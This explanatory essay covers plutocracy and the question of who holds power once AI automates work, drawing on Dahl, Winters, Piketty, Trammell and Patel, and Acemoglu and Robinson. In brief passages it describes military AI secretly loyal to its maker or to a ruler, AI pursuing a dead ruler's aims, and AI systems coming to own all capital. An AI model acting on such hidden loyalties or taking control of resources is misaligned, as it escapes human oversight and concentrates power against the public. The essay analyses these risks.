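# Concentrated wealth and power, and who governs in a society transformed by AI

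## What plutocracy means and what gives ordinary people power

Plutocracy is rule by the wealthy, whether they hold office themselves or steer those who do. People have worried about societies becoming plutocracies since at least ancient Greece, and artificial intelligence (AI) gives that worry a new form. Rulers and employers have always needed other people to grow food, keep accounts, pay taxes and carry weapons. If machines did most of that work, what would make the people who own or command them answer to anyone else?

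The question is partly a forecast about technology, but much of it depends on older ideas about what power is and what ordinary people have had that rulers wanted.

### Power and rule by a few

The political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), treated power as a relation between people: A has power over B in so far as A can bring B to act in ways B would not have chosen anyway. A police officer who diverts traffic off a main road has power over the drivers. A bystander who "commands" them to keep to the right, as they already do, has none. The amount of power is then a difference between two probabilities:

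M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B acts when A tries to get B to act, and p₂ is the probability that B acts when A does not try. Suppose the US Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one. The president's power to get the Senate to raise taxes through a televised appeal is then 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

Dahl distinguished this amount of power from its base, meaning the resources a person can draw on, and from its scope, meaning the actions it can change. A base has no effect until someone uses it. He also doubted that anyone could rank people by power in general. He could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought it would be arbitrary to say which of them had more power, because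 no valid scale combines the number of people affected, the range of their actions and the change in probability. Anyone who claims that the rich have more power than the rest therefore needs to say over whom and about what.

Oligarchy is rule by a few, whether their power rests on arms, party office, priesthood, money or something else. Plutocracy is the kind that rests on wealth. But The Public Source's *What is Oligarchy?* recounts that Aristotle used "oligarchy" for any rule by men who govern because of their wealth. He thought it incidental that they were few, since the rich are few everywhere. The best-known modern account follows Aristotle and uses "oligarchy" to mean plutocracy.

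### Winters on the defence of wealth

In *Oligarchy and Democracy*, a 2011 essay in The American Interest, the Northwestern University political scientist Jeffrey Winters describes oligarchy as the politics of defending wealth. Great fortunes attract threats, so the people who hold them share a political interest in protecting them, however much they disagree about everything else. For most of history they did this with castles and private soldiers. The rich disarmed after the modern state began to enforce property as a legal right, but the state could also tax them, which was a new threat. Winters argues that in a democracy the rich mainly defend their incomes, with lawyers, accountants and lobbyists.

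Winters's book *Oligarchy*, also from 2011, sorts oligarchies into four types, according to a review in La Vie des idées. In a "warring" oligarchy, warlords fight for their own property. In a "ruling" oligarchy, the rich govern together through shared institutions, as in the Roman Republic. In a "sultanistic" oligarchy, a single strongman protects or ruins the others, as Suharto did in Indonesia. In a "civil" oligarchy, the law protects property and the rich don't need to govern. Winters puts the United States in this last group.

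A civil oligarchy can exist within an electoral democracy because its aims are narrow. Winters claims that the very rich hold a near-veto over threats to concentrated wealth, but he finds no common position among them on abortion or immigration. They also have little need to organise, because one of them can spend what tens of thousands of citizens could raise only through long and disciplined coordination. In a later interview, FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters contrasts oligarchs with elites such as Martin Luther King, whose influence came from millions of admirers who could have withdrawn it. An oligarch's fortune does not depend on votes. His more recent book, *The Blind Spot*, goes further and argues, according to the review in Prospect, that the rich dominate through democracy and not in spite of it.

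Winters measures the gap with a Material Power Index, which sets the average resources of the bottom 90 percent of Americans at 1. On the data he had in 2011, the highest incomes scored a little over 10,000 and the largest fortunes 30,000, while the weakest people he counts as oligarchs scored between 125 and 200. In Dahl's terms, the index measures a base of power but not the amount of power. Winters more or less grants this, saying that he knows of no formula for converting dollars into influence and that a person with a billion to spend may not have a thousand times the power of a person with a million.

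In his review in La Vie des idées, Peter Hägel says he thinks Winters often assumes that rulers act to protect wealth, when they may want wealth in order to stay in power. He also objects to the label "oligarchy" for a country where the very rich "merely" control much of their own tax burden. He would speak of "oligarchic elements" there, and he asks what kind of society would not count as an oligarchy under Winters's definitions. This objection does not refute the mechanism Winters describes, since a group can hold a near-veto on one subject and compete like everyone else on the rest. But evidence that the rich can block taxes on themselves is not yet evidence that they rule, which is a much larger claim.

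### Equal votes and equal influence

Political equality means that citizens have equal opportunity to influence collective decisions, which requires more than equal votes. *On Democracy* (Dahl, 1998) lists five criteria. Members of a political community need effective opportunities to make their views known, votes that count equally, a fair chance to learn about the alternatives, and final control over the agenda. The fifth criterion is that all, or nearly all, adult residents have these rights.

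Equal votes give people little power if others control the agenda. Dahl imagines an association whose members speak freely, know the issues and cast equal votes, but may vote only on proposals from an executive committee. Only the largest property owners may sit on the committee, so they can block any proposal that would hurt them before it reaches a vote. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, see a similar problem when AI companies gather "democratic inputs" from the public, because a company that invites input has already decided which questions are open.

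Votes are unusual among what Dahl calls political resources, meaning anything a person can use to influence the conduct of others. Money, information, status, organisation and weapons all belong on the list. Democracies hand out votes equally, while market economies distribute many of the other resources very unequally. Dahl concludes that citizens of such countries are not political equals. He also holds that markets help democracy, because they break up the near-monopoly of landlords and ruling families and spread resources more widely than before. Democracy has existed only in countries with market economies, he observes, and the tension between the two is permanent. (Whether unequal influence would still be wrong in a society where everyone was well off is a separate, moral question.)

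Dahl and Winters are closer on this question than their reputations suggest. In the 1950s Dahl led the pluralists, who responded to talk of an American "power elite" by pointing out that the country had many competing elites. By 1998 he was calling the political effects of unequal wealth a serious violation of democracy's moral foundation. He and Winters still differ on how far the political advantage of money amounts to rule by the wealthy.

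A whole country needs certain political institutions even to approach the five criteria. *What Political Institutions Does Large-Scale Democracy Require?* (Dahl, 2015), a chapter from a later printing of the same book, lists six: elected officials; free, fair and frequent elections; freedom of expression; independent sources of information; freedom to form associations; and citizenship for all adults. Dahl calls a system with all six a polyarchy, or rule by the many.

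Dahl argues that whether a polyarchy lasts depends on conditions that underlie its institutions. He treats three as essential: elected officials control the army and police, citizens and leaders believe in democracy, and no strong foreign power hostile to democracy controls the country. A modern market economy and the absence of sharp conflict between subcultures also help, and he says there are probably other conditions. None of the five refers directly to whether rulers need the people's work, and much of the argument about AI and democracy is about whether that need belongs on the list.

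### What ordinary people can withhold

Leverage is what a group can withhold to make rulers listen to it, and the most familiar kind is work. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million people to run. Whoever directs a project that large has to pay all those people and persuade them that the work is at least acceptable, and any large group of them can stop working.

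The most vivid example of taxpayers' power comes from the rich. From 1913 the United States levied an income tax on roughly the top 1 percent of earners, and the highest rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Many of the rich stopped filing. In 1921, the worst year, their filings averaged 19 percent of the 1916 level, Winters reports in The American Interest, and Congress cut their taxes that year and again in 1924 and 1926. Merely affluent taxpayers, who could not afford the same lawyers, filed more often over the same period. Ordinary taxpayers have less visible leverage, because a government that depends on their taxes has a selfish reason to keep them healthy and productive.

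Military service mattered more at some times than at others. The sociologist G. William Domhoff recounts in *The Four Networks Theory of Power* that between 1302 and 1315, spearmen on foot in close formation defeated armoured nobles on horseback in a series of battles. Lords who had dominated the peasantry with their own arms now needed standing armies of foot soldiers. They turned to the state to raise those armies, and the state became an instrument of their rule, so commoners did not simply gain from the change. But the lords' security now depended on large numbers of men who would fight.

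Domhoff writes that before the first civilisations, ordinary members of a group could restrain a would-be ruler by gossiping about him, scorning him, shunning him or leaving for another group. As a last resort, they could kill him. Fixed hierarchies took hold in places such as floodplains, where farming tied people to the land and made it hard to leave.

Votes also give ordinary people power. Britain widened the suffrage in 1867 and again in 1884, after which most men could vote. People harmed by unregulated markets now had a way to press their case, and Dahl notes that those who demanded regulation often got it, while those who wanted to abolish capitalism never did. Unlike a strike, a vote has force only while officials honour the count. They may do so out of law and habit, or because soldiers, clerks and taxpayers would refuse to serve a government that ignored an election. If the second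 explanation is right, votes depend on the other kinds of leverage and would weaken along with them.

### How one kind of power becomes another

Domhoff builds on the work of another sociologist, Michael Mann, who traces power to four kinds of organisation. Ideological power belongs to organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, such as churches. Economic power comes from producing and distributing goods, military power from organised violence, and political power from regulating a territory. Those who hold any one kind of power can use it to gain another. Medieval merchants lent kings the money to raise armies, and the armies won the merchants new markets. The Catholic Church offered answers about death and guilt, and gained loyalty and income in return. In the FORO interview, Winters says that rich people fund their own parties and become presidents, and that politicians use their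 positions to become rich.

Russell (1938), in *Power*, compared power to energy, which passes continually from one form to another. He thought it a serious error to treat economic power as the source of all the other forms, as many people did in his day. His warning applies to arguments about AI that are based only on ownership. A fortune consists largely of legal claims, which have value because courts and police enforce them, so whoever controls the police may be able to cancel those claims.

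The comparison with energy fails in one respect, because people can change how easily money or force turns into political power, whereas physical laws fix how heat becomes motion. Of the 47 governments that Guatemala, El Salvador, Honduras and Nicaragua had between 1948 and 1982, more than two-thirds took power without free and fair elections, most often through a military coup. Neighbouring Costa Rica abolished its army and stayed democratic. Dahl, who gives both examples, also credits Costa Rica's other advantages, but he thinks they would not have protected its democracy from a coup. Limits on campaign spending are similarly meant to make it harder to turn money into political power.

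### Three changes that AI might bring

AI might change who owns the means of production, whom rulers and employers need, and who commands the machines. These changes can happen separately, though people often discuss them as one.

Ownership matters more as machines replace workers, because a larger part of national income goes to the owners of assets. Economists call that part the capital share. This shift hurts people who live on wages and benefits those who own enough stock.

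People have leverage when their work is needed. Under full automation, machines could do every job that production requires, so a strike would not stop production. Leverage could shrink well before then, and unevenly. Machines might run the factories while the army stayed human, or the army might automate first.

Command is the ability to give machines instructions that they will follow. Owners do not always have it, because shareholders own a company but executives direct it. 80,000 Hours worries most directly about military AI that its builders have trained to obey a head of state personally instead of the law, or that is secretly loyal to the company that made it. A person could use that kind of command without owning anything.

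The three have not always occurred together. Soviet leaders controlled almost the whole economy without private owners, but they still needed workers. Dahl observes that centrally planned economies have always had authoritarian governments, except in Britain and the United States during wartime. In the America of 1894, a few industrialists held enormous wealth, yet Congress passed an income tax aimed only at the richest, which the Supreme Court later struck down. In a future society, every citizen could own an equal share of the machines and receive a good income from it, yet have no work to withhold and no say in what the machines do.

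How much a concentration of power matters depends on whether people could later undo it. Power is entrenched when its distribution becomes very hard to reverse. Past concentrations of wealth and power have often weakened. Winters finds that oligarchs are weakest during wars and deep economic crises; in 1955 the richest 0.1 percent of American families had real incomes 20 percent lower than in 1915–20. Dictators die, and foreign rivals bring regimes down. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could block each of these ways that power can change hands or weaken. A population without valuable work or effective force could not compel a change, AI systems could go on pursuing a dead ruler's aims, and a single world power would have no rivals left. 80,000 Hours also calls its economic routes to such an outcome speculative and says that extreme concentration is far from guaranteed.

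There are four competing views of where these changes lead. The first is that the owners of AI will end up owning almost everything, because income will flow to capital and the largest owners will reinvest it. The second is that democracy will fail once rulers no longer need the people, even if nobody sets out to destroy it. The third is that whoever controls the most capable AI will rule, regardless of who legally owns it. The fourth is that competition between companies and states, together with courts, elections and taxes, will keep power widely spread.

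## The view that the owners of AI will end up owning almost everything

The fullest recent case for this view is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that once machines can do all the work, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs, and mostly to those who save hardest and invest for the long run. They assume that governments do not redistribute heavily, and they give no date for full automation.

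### Piketty's claim about the past

The argument starts from *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty held that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, and they earn higher returns because a large fortune can hire better managers and reach more kinds of investment. Piketty showed that the biggest American university endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size.

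Concentrated ownership of something makes incomes very unequal only if that thing earns a large part of national income. Trammell and Patel point out that two firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, and this hardly affects inequality. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent. Piketty's argument therefore depended on that share rising as the rich accumulated more, and on this point Trammell and Patel side with his critics. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, and each new hammer lowers what the other hammers can earn and makes labor more valuable. Saving by the rich thus raised wages and cut the return on capital, so the inequality that came from saving corrected itself.

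The evidence that capital does not easily replace labour is fairly strong. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found this, at least for the United States. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Piketty's main counterevidence is that Britain and France had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century, and that capital's share of income fell, when it should have risen if capital did not easily replace labour. Rognlie (2014) objects in *A note on Piketty and diminishing returns to capital* that Piketty treated the real price of capital as constant, although rising prices caused most of the increase in the ratio of capital to income. A later working paper weakened another of Rognlie's criticisms, according to Equitable Growth's *Thomas Piketty, depreciation and the elasticity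 of substitution*, but the 77 studies do not depend on that criticism.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is a number for how easily machines replace labour. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 2. Economists often build it into a constant-elasticity production function:

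Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is the weight on capital. If capital and labour each earn what their last unit adds to output, the capital share is:

aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

If the weight on capital is 0.3, and capital and labour are measured so that both start at 1, the capital share starts at 30 percent. If capital per worker then grows 100-fold and the elasticity is 2, ρ is ½ and 100^½ is 10, so the capital share rises to 3/(3 + 0.7), or about 81 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5 instead, ρ is −1 and 100^−1 is 0.01, so the share falls to 0.003/(0.003 + 0.7), which is under 1 percent.

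| Elasticity | Output | Wages | Total income of capital owners | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 2.0 | × 0.02 | 0.4% |
| 1 | × 4.0 | × 4.0 | × 4.0 | 30% |
| 2 | × 13.7 | × 3.7 | × 37 | 81% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 0.5, owners who have a hundred times as many machines earn a fiftieth of their old income. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp and nobody will pay for water.

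At an elasticity of 2, the owners gain enormously, but wages also almost quadruple. A rising capital share therefore need not make workers poorer, though it does make them less necessary to production. A strike by every worker would cut output by 91 percent before the growth in capital, but by only 34 percent after it. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same strike would stop production entirely both before and after.

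### What full automation would change

Trammell and Patel argue that with advanced enough robots, labour stops being the bottleconeck, because other robots can do the work. Machines would then stay useful as they multiply, and the share of income that goes to their owners would approach 100 percent. Most formal models give the same result. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the capital share approaches 100 percent even when tasks substitute poorly for each other, because machines take over more and more of the tasks. Low elasticities of substitution in today's data therefore do not settle what would happen later.

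In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, but not that the share would reach 100 percent. Albrecht starts from the return savers need, which is perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, plus enough to cover the value their machines lose. AI hardware loses value quickly because next year's model is better, and Albrecht thinks 30 percent a year is plausible. Capital then has to earn about 33 percent a year, however much of it already exists, or people stop adding to it.

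The return on capital would struggle to stay above Albrecht's hurdle for ever. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the return on each unit of capital keeps falling towards 30 percent of its starting level, so it would have to start at 110 percent a year to stay above the hurdle. If it started lower, capital would stop growing at some point, perhaps with owners receiving 60 or 70 percent of income and workers the rest.

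Capital might still keep growing if machines build more machines. In a simple model from a later essay by Trammell, Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the stock of capital grows at a yearly rate of sA − δ, where A is how many robots one robot can build in a year, s is the fraction of their time robots spend building more robots, and δ is the fraction of robots that wear out each year. If a robot can build one copy of itself a year and 30 percent wear out, the stock grows as long as robots spend more than 30 percent of their time building. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) frames the matter similarly, as whether saving from the machine economy can pay to keep that economy going.

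Albrecht's objection therefore depends largely on how fast machines can reproduce, which nobody knows. Shortages of land or energy could also stop the growth, but much of the income would then go to whoever owned the land and energy. Trammell and Patel put the share of income from natural resources at about 5 percent today and expect it to approach 100 percent in the very long run.

Even if Albrecht is right only about the next few decades, his point matters for politics, because if workers earn 30 percent of national income, firms still need them.

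Albrecht also objects to the remedy that Trammell and Patel propose, a global and progressive tax on capital. Suppose savers insist on a 5 percent return after tax. If a government takes half of all capital income, they will fund only projects that earn at least 10 percent. Firms then use fewer machines, each worker produces less, and wages fall. The easier it is to build machines or move them abroad, the more of the tax falls on workers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), answers that the government could give the revenue to the people who lost out. Albrecht's warning matters most while most people live on wages. Once wages are a small part of income, people would lose little from a fall in wages compared with what they could receive from the tax.

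### Why some owners would pull away from others

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is half the average gap between two people chosen at random, divided by the average amount. Trammell and Patel give the US figures as 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

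But people own different mixes of assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Real estate makes up about half of what the poorest 50 percent own, and a cheap house is of no use for making robots or running data centres. Publicly traded shares would probably do much better, but their ownership is very unequal, with a Gini coefficient over 0.9. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of these shares, and the bottom half own 1 percent.

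Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep growing beyond this single jump, because small differences in growth rates compound. Take two equal fortunes, one growing at 6 percent a year and the other at 4 percent. After a century, the first has multiplied about 339 times and the second about 51 times, so they make up 87 percent and 13 percent of the total. An owner can achieve the faster growth without special talent, simply by reinvesting more. If both earn 10 percent a year, and one reinvests 60 percent of that income while the other reinvests 40 percent, their fortunes will grow at exactly these rates.

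Higher returns would speed this up a great deal. If capital earned 100 percent a year, the same two savers' fortunes would grow at 60 and 40 percent a year and reach the 87-to-13 split in about 14 years. In the past, heavy saving lowered returns and raised wages, which slowed the concentration of wealth. Trammell and Patel think saving would no longer have these effects under full automation.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, questions whether the rich would keep saving, because he doubts that many people want wealth for its own sake. In an interview with Patel in June 2026, he said that the great industrialists built libraries, and that people usually accumulate money to enjoy it or to win admiration. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, because their part of the economy would grow much faster than the rest. Imas said he had nothing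 to say about that. Trammell added that such people already exist but have not taken over the economy, because their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

### Private companies

Ordinary savers also have trouble investing in the fastest-growing companies. New firms often grow most rapidly while they are still private, when only founders, early employees and large investors can own them. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. They think this is mainly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess. They expect the trend to continue, but say AI might reverse it by making such firms easier to value.

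Two of the largest private companies have since gone public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, and its value briefly passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Index funds, which buy every company on a list, will put such shares in many pension accounts. Trammell told Patel in June that he expected investing in the whole economy to become easier, despite the recent growth of private firms.

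The stock market listings of AI companies weaken this argument, though less than it might seem. Choe (2026), in *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't*, notes that companies used to go public when they were much smaller, whereas the AI giants grew enormous on private money. Ordinary savers missed that growth. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for retail investors. But the whole offering came to no more than about 6 percent of the company, so the retail portion was at most roughly 1 percent of the company. People with no savings still get nothing from these listings.

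### Inheritance

Today most people build wealth by saving from their wages and spend much of it in old age, so each generation makes a partly fresh start. If wages became negligible, a child's economic position would depend almost entirely on how much the parents owned and how much of it they passed on. Self-made fortunes would also become rare. Founders of new companies now take a large part of the new wealth, so existing investors don't get all of it. Trammell and Patel write that in a fully automated economy, the entrepreneurs would themselves be capital that somebody already owned.

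A family could still lose its fortune by spending it, but Trammell and Patel expect rich people to become better at preventing that. Family trusts can already stop heirs from spending too quickly, and an AI system might follow the founder's instructions more faithfully than a human trustee. US foundations must spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year, which would hardly slow their growth if returns were many times higher. The rich might also live much longer.

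The same logic applies to countries. For 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because importing machines made their underused workers far more productive. If machines needed no workers, that advantage would disappear, and countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

### Whether people would still pay for human work

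Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, argues against the idea that human work would lose its value. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), he notes that 81 percent of the US population worked in agriculture in 1810, and 1 percent did two centuries later. Machines replaced the farm workers, and people found new kinds of work that nobody had imagined. Thompson expects this to happen again because people want other people, including as artists, lovers and podcasters.

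Trammell's later essay shows that this objection is stronger than most economic models allow. He supposes that people's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L is the quantity of human services, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1. Yet if L stays at 1, consumers spend 9 percent of their money on human services when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share rises because machine-made goods become so plentiful that one more adds almost no satisfaction, while human services stay scarce.

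Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) discusses a thought experiment by the economist Garett Jones in which machines become as abundant as air. They would then be free, and their owners would earn nothing. But Mowshowitz points out that if free machines were perfect substitutes for people, nobody would pay for human work either.

There is a little evidence that people value human work for its own sake. Imas described to Patel an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued it much more if they believed a person rather than an AI system had made it. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one did not change. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection to the artist. If so, human work might keep its value only where it stays personal, which would limit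 how much of it people could sell. He also says economists lack the data to tell how many jobs are like this.

Trammell still expects labour's share to fall towards zero, because other things will stay scarce too, including natural beaches and land. People may never tire of buying extra years of life, and armies may keep buying weapons as long as their rivals do. New products will also appear. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people invented other things to buy. Human services also take time to enjoy, and machine-made entertainment may become so good that people won't spend an evening at a concert even if it is free. Trammell told Patel that the effect of full automation on the capital share was ambiguous in theory, and that labour's share falling towards zero was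 only his central prediction.

Even if Thompson is right that most people would spend most of their money on each other's work, those who prefer to buy more machines would save more and, in the long run, own most of the wealth. The demand for human work would then depend on the tastes of people who had grown rich by buying machines instead.

### Whether property would survive

Thompson also finds it odd to imagine machines that can do everything and yet remain under human control and the property law of 2025. Mowshowitz develops this objection by listing the premises that Trammell and Patel state and several that they leave implicit: that people survive and thrive, that they rather than AI systems own most of the capital, that they can still make sensible decisions about it, and that everyone respects private property without limit, even when one person owns a galaxy. He says the conclusion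 obviously follows if all of this is true, but he does not grant that it is. He expects that if AI systems could own property, they would be the best investors and end up with everything.

As a forecast of who will govern, Trammell and Patel's argument depends on its assumptions, though they could reply that they only set out to show what follows from them. If the assumptions fail, who rules depends on how they fail. If AI systems took over the capital, no human group would be in charge. If a government seized it, power would go to whoever ran the government, however little they had owned before. The rich would keep their position only if a state was strong enough to protect enormous fortunes but chose not to take them.

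### From owning to ruling

To rule, the owners of almost everything would still need several things, including control rights (votes over what a company does) as well as income rights (a share of its profits). The two are already separate at SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds a special class of shares with extra votes. Choe reports that officials responsible for public pension funds in California and New York complained that this made him "unfireable without his own consent". Their funds could end up owning part of the company with very little say in it. Rich heirs can also lack control, because their trusts may own a great deal and leave them no decisions to make.

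Owners would also have to want the same things, or one of them would have to be rich enough to act alone. Winters's account of oligarchy suggests they would agree on protecting their fortunes and on little else. And they would have to turn money into political decisions. Mowshowitz is happy for other people to own galaxies as long as he has plenty, but he accepts that great wealth soon becomes power and considers this the best reason to worry about inequality.

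The assumption hardest to defend is that nobody redistributes the wealth along the way. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, and that if it does and countries can cooperate on taxes, redistribution should become easier because society would no longer need to reward hard work. A few owners would therefore end up with almost everything only if voters chose not to tax them, or if the owners gained enough political power to prevent it while they were still far from owning everything. How long voters would have to act depends on the returns on wealth. If two equal fortunes grow at 6 and 4 percent a year, the faster-growing one takes about 36 years to become twice as large as the other, which leaves time for many elections. At 60 and 40 percent, it takes about five years.

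## The view that democracy fails once rulers no longer need the people

Voters can tax the owners of AI only while governments answer to voters. On a second view, that may not last, because governments have listened to ordinary people out of need or fear, and AI could remove both reasons.

### Why elites extend the vote

Much of this argument rests on a theory that is older than the worry about AI. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson (2005) ask why a ruling elite would ever give the vote to people who will use it to tax the elite. They answer that elites do it to avoid something worse.

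In their model, a rich minority governs everyone else. When the citizens threaten strikes, riots or revolution, the elite can offer them money, repress them or widen the vote. The elite usually loses less by offering money than by giving up power, but citizens have good reason to distrust the offer, because the elite can stop paying once the unrest is over. Unrest tends to come with a war or a depression and then pass. Opponents of Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez crippled the economy for two months from December 2002 with an oil strike, but they could not continue indefinitely because they were also hurting their own families.

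Extending the vote commits the elite to redistribution in a way that a promise cannot, because a vote is harder to take back. After Britain extended the vote in 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals built clubs and national networks of organisers to win over the new voters. These would have been useless without elections, so the people who had built them had a reason to defend elections and were now organised enough to do it.

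*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) draws an odd consequence from this argument. Citizens who can only rarely threaten revolt are more likely to get the vote, while those who are a constant threat may get money instead, because the elite knows it will have to face them again, which makes its promises believable. This may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of its day, introduced a welfare state.

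### The conditions, and what AI would change

The model can be written as a few inequalities, simplified here by ignoring the waste that taxes cause. The elite's share of national income is θ. A revolt would destroy a share μ of national income, and the citizens would divide the rest. In a democracy, taxes would move a share T of national income from the elite to the citizens, and p is the probability that the elite keeps a promise to pay the same amount. The elite loses a fraction κ of its income if it represses people.

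- Revolt is tempting if θ > μ.
- A promise of money fails to prevent it if μ < θ − pT.
- The vote prevents it if μ ≥ θ − T.
- The elite prefers widening the vote to repression if κθ ≥ T.

Suppose the richest tenth of a country receives 50 of every 100 units of income. A revolt would destroy 40 units and leave the citizens with 60, which is more than the 50 they have now. In a democracy they would tax all income at 40 percent and share the money equally, which would move 16 units to them and give them 66. The elite's promise to do the same has an even chance of being kept, so it is worth only 8 units. That would bring the citizens to 58, less than the 60 they would get by revolting. Repression would cost the elite 40 percent of its income, or 20 units, so it extends the vote and gives up 16 instead.

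AI could change several of these numbers:

| Change | Elite keeps if it widens the vote | Elite keeps if it represses | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 30 | Widens the vote |
| Repression costs 10 percent of income | 34 | 45 | Represses |
| Elite's share of income rises to 70 percent, and voters would set a 50 percent tax | 40 | 42 | Represses |
| A revolt would destroy 60 percent of income | 34 | 30 | Neither, and keeps all 50 |

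Machines that watch and police people would make repression cheaper. A rising capital share would make revolt more tempting, but it would also give the elite more to lose from democracy. In the model, democracy arises only when inequality is moderate, because citizens of a very equal society have little reason to revolt and the elite of a very unequal one would rather repress them than accept democracy. The model assumes that any revolt the elite fails to repress will succeed, so the last row is only the closest it comes to a hopeless revolt.

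None of these conditions refers directly to whether people's work is useful. Work matters because workers can threaten to strike and because repression interrupts production, but people without jobs can still revolt. Whether they succeed depends largely on the soldiers. In Romania in December 1989, the army sided with the demonstrators, while in Beijing that June, the Chinese government used tanks to crush the protests. On this theory, automating the army and police would endanger democracy more than automating office work would.

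Most rich countries are already democracies, so the question for them is whether an elite would take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson think the same reasoning explains coups. An elite gains from a coup if it would lose more to redistribution than to the coup, and they expect democracy to be less stable where the elite holds land or other assets that are easy to tax. Data centres, like land, are hard to hide or move, although companies can shift the profits from them abroad.

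### The intelligence curse

In the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument on the profit motive rather than fear. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to invest in its people than one that lives on their taxes. Oil states often do worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies, though political scientists dispute how much of this is due to oil. Drago and Laine argue that AI able to replace workers would give every powerful government and company the incentives of an oil state.

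Drago, in an earlier essay also called *The Intelligence Curse*, compared human-level AI to coal or oil rather than to the plough or the steam engine. He expects that only immensely wealthy organisations will be able to produce it and that a few of them will control it. The comparison may understate the danger in one respect, because the ruler of an oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries. It may overstate the danger in another, because people can copy a model but not an oil field. The remedies in *The Intelligence Curse* include putting AI into the hands of ordinary people.

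Governments today depend heavily on taxing human work. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Chris Dorrell reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Dorrell adds that a government that relied on taxes from big technology companies might respond to a narrower set of corporate interests. Even without bribes, a finance minister would have a legitimate reason to protect the companies that provided most of the budget.

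Drago and Laine expect power to stay with the governments and companies that already have it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay that later became part of the series, includes a complaint that many readers thought it was mainly about inequality between people. Its larger concern is that society would have less reason to care about people in general, and that existing powers would become harder to displace.

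### The end of mutual dependence

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory directly. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes a worst case that he considers a "tail risk" and names three mechanisms that could amplify AI's effects.

One mechanism is economic concentration. Governments that want growth and fear China might exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, then finance and guard them. With these advantages, the companies could buy up much of the economy. They could also in effect call a general strike, as unions do now, by refusing a foreign country access to their models. This mechanism depends on leading models staying expensive to build, which Carvalho thought less certain after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025.

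Carvalho's second mechanism, the breakdown of democratic institutions, does not depend on the cost of models. Medieval lords exploited their peasants but depended on them for food. Owners of AI and robots might need nobody, and would then have no selfish reason to pay for schools, pensions or a basic income. They would also have less to fear from unrest. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology reduces later unrest.

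The third is a collapse in people's abilities. In 2023 a Google DeepMind coding system went from matching the median contestant in programming competitions to beating 85 percent of contestants. A student who reads this may decide not to learn to code. If many do the same, the next generation will be easier to replace, which encourages firms to automate more.

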